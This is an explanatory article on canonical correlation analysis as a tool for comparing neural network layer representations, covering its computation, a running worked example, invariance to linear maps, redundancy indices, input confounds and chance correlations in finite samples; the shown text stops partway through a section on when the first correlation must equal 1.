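# Canonical correlation analysis for comparing neural network representations: what the first canonical correlation shows and where it misleads

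## What does canonical correlation analysis compute?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for finding what two sets of measurements of the same cases have in common. Suppose a psychologist has several test scores and several bodily measurements for each of a few hundred people. CCA finds the weighted sum of the test scores and the weighted sum of the bodily measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, then a third, and so on until there are as many pairs as there are measurements in the smaller set. It returns the correlations in descending order, with the weights for each pair.

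Harold Hotelling introduced the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) for questions of this kind, and for others such as how the harvests of several crops relate to the prices of those crops as a group. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks. There the two sets of measurements are the activations (numerical outputs) of two groups of neurons, recorded on the same inputs. The groups may be the same layer in two separately trained networks, two layers of one network, or one layer at two points in its training.

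### Why not compare unit by unit?

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons, that each output one number. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change what the network computes. If two networks start training from different random weights, there is therefore no reason to expect unit 1 of the first to represent the same feature as unit 1 of the second, so we can't compare the networks by matching units by number.

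Reordering the units may not help either, because a feature that one network represents in a single unit may be spread over twenty units in another. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give the lack of neuron-to-neuron alignment as a main reason for using CCA on networks. They cite earlier work in which one-to-one matches between the units of separately trained networks were hard to find.

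The two networks share the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The first layer gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the second gives a matrix Y with n rows and q columns, where q need not equal p. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y, for example, must come from the same image or sentence. All of CCA's results depend on this matching of rows, which is the only link between the two matrices.

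Each column is one unit's output across all the inputs, and each row is the output of all the units on one input. Morcos and colleagues note that both are called "activation vectors". A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, does not fit this format directly because it outputs a grid of values per filter for each input. One has to flatten the grid into a long row or average over it. Morcos and colleagues averaged over positions when they compared networks trained on different labels, so each filter counted as one unit.

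### Variance, covariance and a small example

Suppose two layers have two units each. Four quantities vary independently across inputs: a, b and s, each with variance 1, and e, with variance 0.25. The first layer outputs X = (10a, s) and the second outputs Y = (10b, s + e). Each layer has one high-variance unit that is independent of the other layer and one low-variance unit that carries a shared signal s, with noise e added in the second layer. Suppose also that the number of inputs is unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

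The variance of a unit is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The unit 10a has variance 100 and s has variance 1. In the second layer, 10b has variance 100 and s + e has variance 1.25, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are independent. It also depends on the scale of both units. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations removes that dependence and gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance of s with s + e is 1, so their correlation is 1/√1.25, or 0.894. Every other pairing of a unit in X with a unit in Y has correlation zero.

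A covariance matrix collects these numbers for a whole layer. Cxx contains the covariances among the units of X, Cyy those among the units of Y, and Cxy those between the units of X and the units of Y. In the example, Cxx has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, Cyy has 100 and 1.25, and Cxy has one non-zero entry, the covariance of 1 between the two quiet units.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the better-known relative of CCA, works on a single matrix. It finds the combination of columns with the greatest variance, with the weights held to a fixed overall length, and then the combination with the next greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2025), a mathematical review, describes PCA as a way to find a signal in one large noisy matrix and CCA as a way to find a signal common to two. In the example, the first principal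 component of X is the unit 10a, which accounts for 99% of the layer's variance and has no counterpart in Y, whereas CCA finds the shared signal, which makes up the remaining 1%.

### The problem and its solution

A linear combination of the units of X is a column Xu, where u lists one weight per unit. Its variance is uᵀCxx u, and its covariance with a combination Yv of the other layer is uᵀCxy v. The first canonical correlation, ρ1, is the largest correlation that any choice of weights can reach:

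ρ1 = the maximum over u and v of uᵀCxy v / √(uᵀCxx u · vᵀCyy v)

Doubling u doubles both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so only the proportions among the weights matter. We can therefore choose the lengths of u and v so that both combinations have variance 1. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe this as a trade that turns the ratio into a simple product but adds two constraints.

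Hotelling handled the constraints with Lagrange multipliers. In modern terms, the squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of the matrix Cxx⁻¹ Cxy Cyy⁻¹ Cyx, where Cyx is Cxy with its rows and columns exchanged. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) traces a second method to a 1957 paper by Healy. This method gives the same correlations in four steps that make it easier to see where the values come from.

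Centring comes first: subtract from each column its mean. A unit's average level then has no influence on the result.

The next step is to whiten each side separately. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction in the data has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. One way to whiten the data is to rotate it onto its principal components, divide each component by its standard deviation, and rotate back. In symbols, this multiplies X by Wx, the inverse square root of Cxx, and Y by Wy, the inverse square root of Cyy. Whitening requires that no unit be an exact linear combination of the others, because a direction with zero variance cannot be rescaled to variance 1. In the example, the units within each layer are already uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them, which removes the factor of ten. X becomes (a, s) and Y becomes (b, (s + e)/1.118), where 1.118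 is the square root of 1.25.

Then compute the covariances between the two whitened sides:

M = Wx Cxy Wy

Any combination of whitened units whose weights have length 1 also has variance 1. The covariance between two such combinations therefore equals their correlation, and the denominator in the formula for ρ1 is 1. For the two small layers, M is a 2 × 2 matrix whose only non-zero entry, 0.894, is the one for the pair of quiet units.

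The last step is to take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of M, which writes it as a product F D Gᵀ. F and G each have perpendicular columns of length 1. D has non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first singular value is the largest value that fᵀMg can take among all vectors f and g of length 1, and the first columns of F and G attain it. CCA maximizes this same quantity, so the singular values of M are the canonical correlations. Undoing the whitening gives the weights in the original units, u = Wx f and v = Wy g.

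In the example, M is already diagonal apart from the order of its entries, so it needs no further decomposition. The canonical correlations are ρ1 = 0.894 and ρ2 = 0. The first pair of weight vectors is u = (0, 1) and v = (0, 0.894). They select s on one side and a rescaled s + e on the other, and give the two loud units no weight. The second pair selects the loud units, which are uncorrelated. Researchers who want a single score often take the mean of the canonical correlations, here 0.447. The mean of their squares, which Klabunde and colleagues list as the other standard choice, is 0.4.

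The second and later pairs also maximize correlation, but each new combination must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones from its own side. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove by contradiction that it is then also uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the other side. Suppose some combination in X were uncorrelated with the first X combination but correlated with the first Y combination. Tilting the first X combination slightly towards it would produce a gain in correlation proportional to the tilt and a loss proportional only to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt would therefore raise the correlation above its maximum, which is impossible. CCA thus reduces all the correlations between two layers to a set of separate pairs, at most as many as the narrower layer has units.

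Some of these pairs may have correlation zero, as the second pair does in the example (ρ2 = 0). Morcos and colleagues write that the procedure ends with as many non-zero correlations as the narrower layer has units, which is nearly always true in a finite sample but is not required by the definition. Hotelling interpreted the number of non-zero canonical correlations as the number of independent components the two sets share, which correctly gives one in the example.

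Uurtio and colleagues drew 60 observations of four independent random variables, a1 to a4. They then added noise to a3 to make b1, to a1 to make b2, and to a4 with its sign reversed to make b3. CCA returned correlations of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92, one for each of these relations. The first pair had nearly all its weight on a3 and b1. The correlation between a4 and b3 was −0.94, but the corresponding canonical correlation was positive because CCA gave the two variables weights of opposite sign. Since the weights can always reverse a negative correlation in this way, canonical correlations run from 0 to 1. The eigenvalue method and the SVD gave the same three correlations, though some of the weight vectors had all their signs flipped, which is equally correct.

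### Directions, variates and loadings

Each canonical correlation comes with three objects, which authors do not always distinguish. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado, 2024) calls the weight vectors u and v the canonical directions, and the columns Xu and Yv, which have one value per input, the canonical variates. The third object, the loading, relates a variate back to the individual units. Wells and colleagues define it as the covariance between each unit and the variate, but warn that the literature uses the word for several things. Dividing this covariance by the unit's standard deviation gives a correlation, which Uurtio and colleagues describe under its older name, structure correlation. The correlation is easier to interpret, because a loading of 0.9 means that the unit and the variate rise and fall together closely.

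The distinction between weights and loadings hardly matters in this example, because the quiet unit of X has all the weight and a loading of 1, while the loud unit has a weight and loading of 0. It matters a great deal when the units of a layer correlate with each other. Suppose a third network carries the same information as the first but mixes it differently, so that its two units output 10a and 10a + s. Recovering s then requires subtracting the first unit's output from the second's.

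| | Layer with units (10a, s) | Layer with units (10a, 10a + s) |
|---|---|---|
| First canonical direction | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| First canonical variate | s | s |
| Loadings of the two units | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.10 |
| Highest correlation of any unit with any unit of Y | 0.894 | 0.089 |
| Canonical correlations with Y | 0.894 and 0 | 0.894 and 0 |

In the mixed layer, the first unit has a weight as large as the second's, but its loading is exactly zero and it does not vary with s. Its weight cancels the 10a in the second unit, because the shared signal is in the difference between the two. Using the weights to judge importance would therefore wrongly credit the first unit with half of the shared signal, and using the loadings would lead to the wrong conclusion that the layer barely contains s. A search for matching units would also miss the signal, since the best pair in the table correlates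 at only 0.089, while CCA gives 0.894.

Weights are also unstable. Suppose two units are nearly copies, with one outputting s and the other s + 0.01d, where d is unrelated to s and has variance 1. Weights of 1 and 0 give the variate s. Weights of 5 and −4 give s − 0.04d, which correlates with s at 0.999. Because these variates are so similar, a small change in the inputs may switch the calculation from one set of weights to the other, while the loadings of both units stay close to 1. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction*, a study that relates brain measurements to behaviour, warns of this sensitivity and favours loadings for judging which variables matter. In simulations modelled on data from the human gut, Wells and colleagues found that variates and loadings were easier to estimate than weights, and that very different weights could lead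 to very similar variates. Many units in a neural network layer may carry overlapping information, so it seems safer to trust the variates more than the weights.

### Angles between subspaces

Two layers can be compared even if they differ in width and have no units in common, provided they receive the same inputs. Hotelling gave each of the n inputs its own axis and drew each unit as a vector whose coordinates are its centred activations on those inputs. This puts the units of both layers in the same n-dimensional space, where the angles between them can be measured. In the usual picture, each unit is an axis and each input is a point, so the two layers occupy different spaces and an angle between something in one and something in the other is undefined.

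In this space the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Arrows that point the same way have correlation 1, and perpendicular arrows have correlation 0. The linear combinations of a layer's p units form a flat subspace through the origin. This subspace is a line for one unit, a plane for two, and has at most p dimensions for p units. Comparing two layers then means comparing how their subspaces are oriented. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. Each later correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to those already used. Mathematicians call these angles the principal angles. The idea is older than its statistical use, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin credit it to the French mathematician Camille Jordan's 1875 *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*.

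The smallest angle between the two planes in the example is 26.6 degrees, whose cosine is 0.894, and the other is a right angle. Hotelling called this arrangement "semi-perpendicular", meaning that every line in each plane is perpendicular to some line in the other. Without the noise e, the smallest angle would be zero and the planes would meet along the line of s. Karakasis and Saad explain that, in general, a canonical correlation equals 1 exactly when the two subspaces share a line, so that some combination of one layer's units reproduces some combination of the other's without error. All the canonical correlations are zero when every line in one subspace is perpendicular to every line in the other.

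The geometry also determines how far the variates are unique. If the canonical correlations all differ, each pair of variates is fixed, except that the signs of both can be flipped together. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that if two correlations are equal, rotating the two corresponding variates on each side by the same amount gives an equally good solution. In the limiting case, two layers span the same subspace, so all their correlations are 1 and any set of perpendicular variates is a solution. Researchers should therefore be wary of interpreting each variate separately when two canonical correlations are close together.

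### Why linear maps leave the correlations unchanged

The mixed layer in the table had the same canonical correlations as the original because mixing a layer's units with any invertible matrix leaves these correlations unchanged. Let A be an invertible p × p matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, and replace X by XA. Every combination Xu is still available, since XA multiplied by the weights A⁻¹u gives Xu, and no new combination appears. The new units therefore span the same subspace, and its angles with the other subspace stay the same. The same holds for Y, which can be multiplied by a different invertible matrix. Karakasis and Saad prove this in matrix form by showing that such maps turn M into O₁MO₂ᵀ, where O₁ and O₂ are rotations or reflections, which never alter singular values. Adding a constant to any unit also makes no difference, because the calculation starts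 by centring.

A measure is invariant to a transformation that leaves it unchanged, and Hotelling wanted this invariance from the start. In his view, the relation between a person's build and their test scores should not depend on whether we record shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, or shoulder height and total height. The second pair of measurements comes from the first by the same kind of mixing that took (10a, s) to (10a, 10a + s). Hotelling also proved the converse, which is a stronger result. Any quantity that is computed from the covariances and unaffected by such mixing within each set must be a function of the canonical correlations. One example is the mutual information between two sets of jointly Gaussian variables, which measures how much knowing one set reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the sum of −½ log(1 − ρ²) over the canonical pairs. If a,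 b, s and e are all Gaussian, the two layers of the example share −½ log 0.2, or about 1.16 bits.

This invariance is appealing for neural networks because a layer's activations usually go next into a linear step, where each unit of the following layer takes a weighted sum of them. Suppose one of these sums should equal s. If the present layer outputs (10a, s), weights of 0 and 1 give s. If it outputs (10a, 10a + s), weights of −1 and 1 do the same. More generally, if an invertible matrix A multiplies the activations, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues report that the SVCCA paper, which introduced an earlier CCA-based method for networks, argued on these grounds that a similarity measure should ignore such differences.

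Some evidence suggests that this helps in practice. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image networks either on correct labels or on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A weighted form of CCA showed that the later layers were more alike among networks trained on correct labels than among those trained on shuffled labels. Cosine and Euclidean distances, which compare activations unit by unit, did not show this difference. They attribute this to each network having learned a different linear transform of a similar solution.

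Klabunde and colleagues also record an objection from Kornblith and colleagues that training is not invariant to linear maps. A suitable next layer might be able to compute the same things from either of two layers, but gradient descent, which trains the network by adjusting its weights step by step, may find that next layer more easily for one than for the other. This objection seems right, though limited in scope. If the first layer in the example outputs (10a, 0.001s) instead of (10a, s), CCA still gives 0.894, because whitening rescales the second unit to variance 1 however small its variance was. But the next layer would need a weight a thousand times larger to make the same use of s, and training that starts from small random weights could take a long time to reach it.

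## What does the first canonical correlation show?

In the running example, the best-matched weighted sums of the two layers correlate at ρ1 = 0.894. The square of this correlation is 0.80, so a straight-line prediction of either sum from the other accounts for 80% of its variance. A linear readout, such as a probe trained on the layer or a unit in the next layer before its nonlinearity, can compute only weighted sums of this kind. A high ρ1 therefore means that at least one linear readout of each representation agrees closely with a linear readout of the other on these inputs.

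A low ρ1 is more informative. Because ρ1 is a maximum, a value of 0.1 would mean that no linear readout of the first layer correlates at more than 0.1 with any linear readout of the second. A high value guarantees only one good pair. (All of this assumes plenty of inputs, since with few inputs and many units ρ1 comes out high by chance.)

The restriction to "these inputs" matters because results can depend heavily on which inputs are chosen. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested how well speech models reproduce the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Pre-trained models outperformed simple spectral features, which involve no learning, by 0.0545. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. They did not use CCA, but a researcher chooses the inputs before applying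 any measure, so the same caution should hold for ρ1. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), language models represented six-word sentences more consistently when the sentences were more predictable, though the partial correlation was only 0.19.

### One shared direction or many?

ρ1 describes a single pair of directions and gives no information about the rest, except that none of them correlates more strongly. Consider three hypothetical pairs of layers, with 100 units in each layer.

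| Canonical correlations | ρ1 | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.95, the other 99 at 0 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.009 |
| Thirty at 1, the other 70 at 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All 100 at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The first two pairs have nearly the same ρ1, although the first shares only one direction and the second shares thirty perfectly. The mean canonical correlation distinguishes those two pairs but is the same for the second and third, which differ just as much. The second pair matches perfectly in some directions and is unrelated in the rest, while the third is weakly correlated in every canonical direction.

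The mean square has the clearest interpretation of the three. It is the share of the narrower layer's variance that the other layer can predict linearly, once the narrower layer is whitened so that all its directions count equally. In the running example it is 0.4, because the second layer predicts 80% of the variance in one whitened direction and none in the other. The plain mean is the average cosine of the principal angles, which is harder to interpret.

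The mean square differs across all three rows, but different sets of correlations can have the same mean square. For example, nine correlations at 1 and 91 at 0 would also give 0.09, the same as the third row. Only the full list of correlations, often called the spectrum, shows how many directions the layers share and how strongly, provided that we can tell the small correlations from sampling noise.

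The number of shared directions varies a good deal between studies. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (Wang, Smallwood and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial on CCA for brain research, describes a study by Smith and colleagues that related brain connectivity to behaviour and lifestyle in about 500 people. Only one pair of variates was statistically significant, so the first correlation summarised the result well. Xia and colleagues related brain connectivity to psychiatric symptoms in about 1,000 young people, using a variant of CCA that sets many weights to zero. They found four linked patterns, which they labelled mood, psychosis, fear and externalising behaviour, and the first correlation alone would have covered only one of them.

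Some studies reduce the number of dimensions in each layer's representation before running CCA. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, compares how vision-language models represent words when the prompt comes with no image, a blank image, noise or a matching photograph. It keeps only the ten highest-variance components of each representation, which gives ten canonical correlations, and averages the results over different versions of the prompt. This comparison leaves out whatever the layers share in lower-variance directions.

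### How much of the activity is shared?

In the running example, the first canonical direction accounts for 1/101, or about 1%, of the variance of the first layer, X = (10a, s). The second layer predicts 80% of the variance of s and none of the variance of 10a, so it predicts only about 0.8% of the first layer's variance, even though ρ1 is 0.894.

Neither the full set of canonical correlations nor any summary of them can show how much of the layer's variance the shared signal holds. If the loud unit output a instead of 10a, the shared signal would hold half of the variance, but every canonical correlation would stay the same. This limitation follows from the invariance that Hotelling wanted. *Some symmetric, invariant measures of multivariate association* (1979) therefore treats association and redundancy as separate quantities.

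Stewart and Love proposed the redundancy index in 1968 to fill this gap. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) sets out the calculation:

1. Take the loadings of a layer's units on each of its canonical variates, in the form of correlations.
2. For each variate, square the loadings and average them over the units. The result is the share of the units' variance that the variate accounts for.
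3. Multiply this share by the squared canonical correlation of the pair.
4. Add up the products over all the pairs.

For the layer (10a, s), the loadings on the first variate are 0 and 1, so their mean square is 0.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.4, and the second pair adds nothing because its correlation is zero. The index is therefore 40%, fifty times the 0.8% above. It is so much higher because correlations don't depend on a unit's scale, so the index gives the low-variance unit as much weight as the high-variance one. That makes sense for questionnaires and bodily measurements, where the scale is often arbitrary. It is less obviously right for a network, where a unit with ten times the spread has ten times the effect on the next layer if the weights are equal. To measure the share of actual variance, one can replace the correlations with covariances between the units and the variates. Dividing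 the sum of their squares by the layer's total variance gives 1/101, and multiplying by 0.8 gives about 0.8%.

The index also depends on how the layer mixes information across its units. For the mixed layer (10a, 10a + s), it drops from 40% to 0.4% because both units are at most faintly correlated with s. The covariance version only falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, and rotating the layer would not change it.

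Unlike a canonical correlation, the redundancy index depends on which layer is being explained. Suppose we add 98 units to the second layer, all unrelated to the first layer. Then ρ1 remains 0.894 and the index for the first layer stays at 40%, but the index for the second layer falls to 0.8%. This difference can be useful when comparing a small network with a large one, because the large network may represent most of what the small one does and much that the small one does not.

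Johansson and Narayan, in *Bimultivariate Redundancy Maximization*, cite Miller and Farr's 1971 result that rotating the complete set of canonical variates leaves the total redundancy unchanged. This total is the average R² from predicting each unit of one layer from all the units of the other, so ordinary regression gives the same number without CCA. The canonical variates are useful only for dividing the total into parts, and they may not be the best choice for that. DeSarbo, in *Canonical/redundancy factoring analysis*, credits Van den Wollenberg (1977) with a method that chooses variates to maximise redundancy instead of correlation.

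### What does the shared direction encode?

Interpretation usually starts with the loadings. In the study by Smith and colleagues, measures of intelligence and memory were at one end of the first behavioural variate and measures of lifestyle at the other, so the variate was fairly easy to interpret. Units in a neural network seldom have labels like "memory score", so their loadings show where in the layer the shared signal is, but not what it means. The variate itself may be more useful. It has one value per input, so one can correlate it with known properties of the inputs, such as sentence length or image brightness, or look at the inputs where it is highest and lowest.

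The first canonical direction also depends on the comparison layer. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues warn that CCA shows which variables matter in relation to the other dataset, not which matter in a dataset by itself. If we compared (10a, s) with a third layer that carried a but not s, the first direction would pick out the 10a unit. It would therefore be a mistake to call s "the main feature" of the first layer based on its ρ1 with the second.

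The correlation also does not show which layer has the noise. In the example, the first layer carries s exactly and the second adds noise to it. But ρ1 would also be 0.894 if both layers carried equally noisy copies of a third signal, with 89.4% of each copy's variance coming from that signal. Someone with only the two sets of activations could not tell these cases apart.

Two layers can also share a signal but encode it very differently. Shu and Qu (2019), in *CDPA*, separate the hidden factors that two datasets have in common from the coefficients with which each dataset's variables are built from those factors. They argue that earlier methods looked for common factors but ignored common patterns in the coefficients. Canonical correlations don't capture these patterns either, because they are invariant to linear mixing. Comparing the coefficients requires deciding which variable in one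 dataset corresponds to which in the other, which Shu and Qu treat as a graph-matching problem when the order of the variables is arbitrary. For neural networks, this means matching units, a difficulty that CCA was meant to avoid.

Even a well-understood shared direction may have no effect on a network's output. If the next layer gives s a weight of zero in both networks, s has no effect on either output through that layer, yet ρ1 is still 0.894 because CCA uses only the activations. Testing whether a network uses a direction requires changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined CCA across 23 language models with interventions.

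### Why ρ1 is often close to 1

Two networks that receive the same inputs are likely to share some information about them, regardless of what the networks have learned. Most image networks probably retain some information about an image's brightness, and most language models probably retain some about a sentence's length. If a weighted sum of activations can recover such a property from each of the two layers being compared, the first canonical correlation, ρ1, will be close to 1.

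Adding a third unit to each layer of the running example shows the effect. In the first layer, the new unit outputs brightness g, with variance 1. In the second, it outputs g plus noise with variance 0.01. The canonical correlations are now 0.995, 0.894 and 0. If an unrelated signal replaces the second layer's copy of s, they become 0.995, 0 and 0. The layers no longer share s, the more interesting of their two common signals, but ρ1 is unchanged. The mean correlation drops from 0.63 to 0.33.

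The best measurements of this problem are for other similarity measures. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, studied centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes the similarity between each pair of inputs within each layer and then compares the two layers' tables of similarities. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to all the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. On 20 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95, though they should have had much more in common. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the images themselves, because images with similar pixels tend to remain similar in the early layers of almost any network.

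Their correction removes this shared component by regression. Let K be a layer's table of similarities between inputs and K₀ the same table for the raw inputs. They find the number α that makes αK₀ fit K best, and replace K with K − αK₀. After doing this for both layers, they compute CKA as before. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, which is the expected order.

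Cui and colleagues also tested whether the measures could distinguish 50 genuine pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure identified every genuine pair. Ordinary CKA identified none when the random networks were made by adding noise to the weights, and 28% when they were made by shuffling the weights. From the fifth block onwards, the corrected measure also identified almost none. They suggest that the deeper layers may really differ because the networks had trained on different classes of images, or that the influence of the input is no longer a simple additive term by that depth.

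Later work, such as *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), uses the corrected form of CKA to compare models. Other researchers have used controls to show how much of a score the inputs can account for. On the vowel task, Khaous and Wisniewski's pre-trained models had a median score of 0.90. Spectral features with no learning scored 0.85, and untrained networks with the same architectures as the trained ones scored 0.50. Ordinary signal processing is therefore enough to reach 0.85, a score that would look impressive without the comparison.

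Another option is to choose inputs that do not differ in obvious ways. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in their representations. Agreement was 0.48 across varied sentences and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form. It was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning but different wording, so shared sensitivity to topic cannot fully explain the agreement, although such paraphrases may still differ in simple ways such as length. On web text, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 over pairs of very close neighbours, which means the models agreed much more on the broad layout than on fine distinctions.

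None of these studies measured ρ1, but it is probably more susceptible to the problem than the measures they used. A shared property raises CKA much only if it accounts for a good part of the variation between inputs, whereas it can raise ρ1 through a single direction, however little variance that direction has.

The corresponding correction for CCA is to regress the known property out of every unit in both layers and run CCA on what remains. In the three-unit example, removing brightness leaves nothing of the first layer's third unit, so we drop it. ρ1 is then 0.894 for the pair that shares s and 0 for the pair that does not. This correction works only for properties that someone has thought of and measured. Regressing out the entire input does not remove this limitation, because even a 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and with fewer images than that, a regression on all the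 pixels will generally fit every unit perfectly and leave nothing to compare. Whether a property counts as a confounder also depends on the task. If the task is to judge lighting, brightness is part of what the networks should learn, and removing it would hide a real similarity.

### When is ρ1 the right summary?

The main argument for using ρ1 is that an average can hide a single shared factor. In the first row of the table above, two layers share only one direction, with a correlation of 0.95, and their mean correlation is below 0.01. A researcher checking whether two networks both track a particular quantity could easily dismiss that mean as noise.

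Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in hypothesis testing. Roy's largest-root test uses only the largest canonical correlation, while Pillai's trace, a common alternative, adds up the squares of all of them. Johnstone and Nadler (2013), in *Roy's Largest Root Test Under Rank-One Alternatives*, compared the two in simulations with six groups of 20 cases and six measurements per case. Comparing groups this way is a form of CCA in which group membership is one of the two sets of variables. The group averages differed along a single direction, and both tests had a 1% false-alarm rate. At weak, middling and strong signal levels, the largest-root test detected the difference 35%, 64% and 87% of the time, compared with 25%, 47% and 70% for Pillai's trace. When only one direction carries a signal, the other terms in the sum add only noise. A layer with hundreds of directions has many more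 such terms, so the advantage of ρ1 may well be larger there.

Johnstone and Nadler do not recommend the largest root for general use, and note that no single test is best in every situation. If two layers are weakly correlated along many directions, as in the third row of the table, a sum uses much more of the evidence than a maximum. Saturation is a further problem for networks, because the factor of interest may come second or third behind something like brightness. ρ1 therefore seems most useful for testing whether two layers share anything linear at all once the obvious properties of the inputs are removed. The spectrum together with a measure of redundancy is a better guide to how similar the layers are overall.

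## What does CCA report when two representations share nothing?

The running example has so far assumed an unlimited number of inputs, so its canonical correlations were the true ones. With limited inputs, CCA has to estimate the covariances, and the estimates are almost never exactly zero even when the true values are. Suppose the second layer outputs (10b, t) instead of (10b, s + e), where t is a new signal unrelated to s. The layers now share nothing, so both true canonical correlations are zero. But on any 100 inputs, s and t will be slightly correlated by chance, typically by about 0.08 in either direction.

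When two representations share nothing, CCA still reports a correlation, and it is larger than a typical chance correlation. CCA searches all the weighted sums on both sides for the pair that agrees best on the recorded inputs, and some of that agreement is always coincidence. For these two-unit layers, ρ1 averages about 0.18 on 100 inputs, more than twice the figure for a single pair of units. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that when layers of fixed width share nothing, the squared correlations shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, so 10,000 inputs would bring ρ1 down to about 0.018. A few thousand inputs are therefore enough to keep the chance correlation small for narrow layers, but not for layers with hundreds or thousands of units, because each extra unit adds a weight that the search can adjust to fit coincidences.

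### How large is the chance correlation?

An ordinary regression that predicts pure noise from p unrelated units over n inputs still accounts for about p/n of the noise's variance, because it has p adjustable weights to fit n values. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, that is 10% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.32. CCA also adjusts the target, choosing among all weighted sums of the second layer's units. If that layer also has 100 units, this extra freedom nearly doubles the correlation.

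Let c stand for p/n, and suppose both layers have p units whose activations are Gaussian and independent of the other layer's. As p and n grow together, with c fixed below one half, the first canonical correlation approaches a definite limit:

ρ1 → 2√(c(1 − c))

For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, c is 0.1 and the limit is 2√0.09, or 0.60. For 4,096 units, a common width in language models, and 10,000 inputs, c is 0.41 and the limit is 0.98, so chance alone would produce a ρ1 of about 0.98 between two such layers.

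This is a special case of a formula in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review. For layers of p and q units and n inputs, the limit of ρ1 is √((p/n)(1 − q/n)) + √((q/n)(1 − p/n)), and the two terms are equal when p = q. They checked the theory on simulated noise, using layers of 100 and 150 units and 500 inputs. The squared correlations followed the predicted curve, whose upper end corresponds to a ρ1 of 0.86.

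| Units in each layer | Inputs | ρ1 by chance | Mean square by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

With p units and n inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation expected by chance is p/n, the share of noise that a regression can fit. This is much lower than the chance value of ρ1, but it also grows with width. Keeping the chance value of ρ1 below 0.1 takes about 400 inputs per unit, or 1.6 million for a layer of 4,096 units.

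Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the distribution of the chance correlations does not depend on the covariances within each layer, which follows from CCA's invariance to linear mixing. A unit that outputs only faint noise therefore adds as much to the chance value as the unit with the highest variance in the layer.

The chance value also varies very little. For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, their formula for the fluctuations implies an average ρ1 of about 0.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If someone compared five pairs of unrelated networks, the results would be nearly identical, and they could easily mistake that consistency for real structure.

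The activations of real networks are not Gaussian, but this probably matters little, since the review cites extensions of these results to other distributions. The assumption that inputs are independent is more serious. Tokens from the same document share a topic and style, so ten thousand tokens from fifty documents are not ten thousand independent inputs. The effective n is then smaller than the number of rows, and the chance correlation is higher than the formula gives.

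### When ρ1 has to equal 1

The two unrelated layers, (10a, s) and (10b, t), have a ρ1 of exactly 1 when they are recorded on only four inputs. Each unit's centred activations are four values that sum to zero, so they lie in a three-dimensional space. Each layer spans a plane through the origin of that space, and two such planes always meet in at least a line. Any nonzero point on that line is both a weighted sum of the first layer's centred units and a weighted sum of the second's, so the two sums are equal on all four inputs and perfectly correlated.

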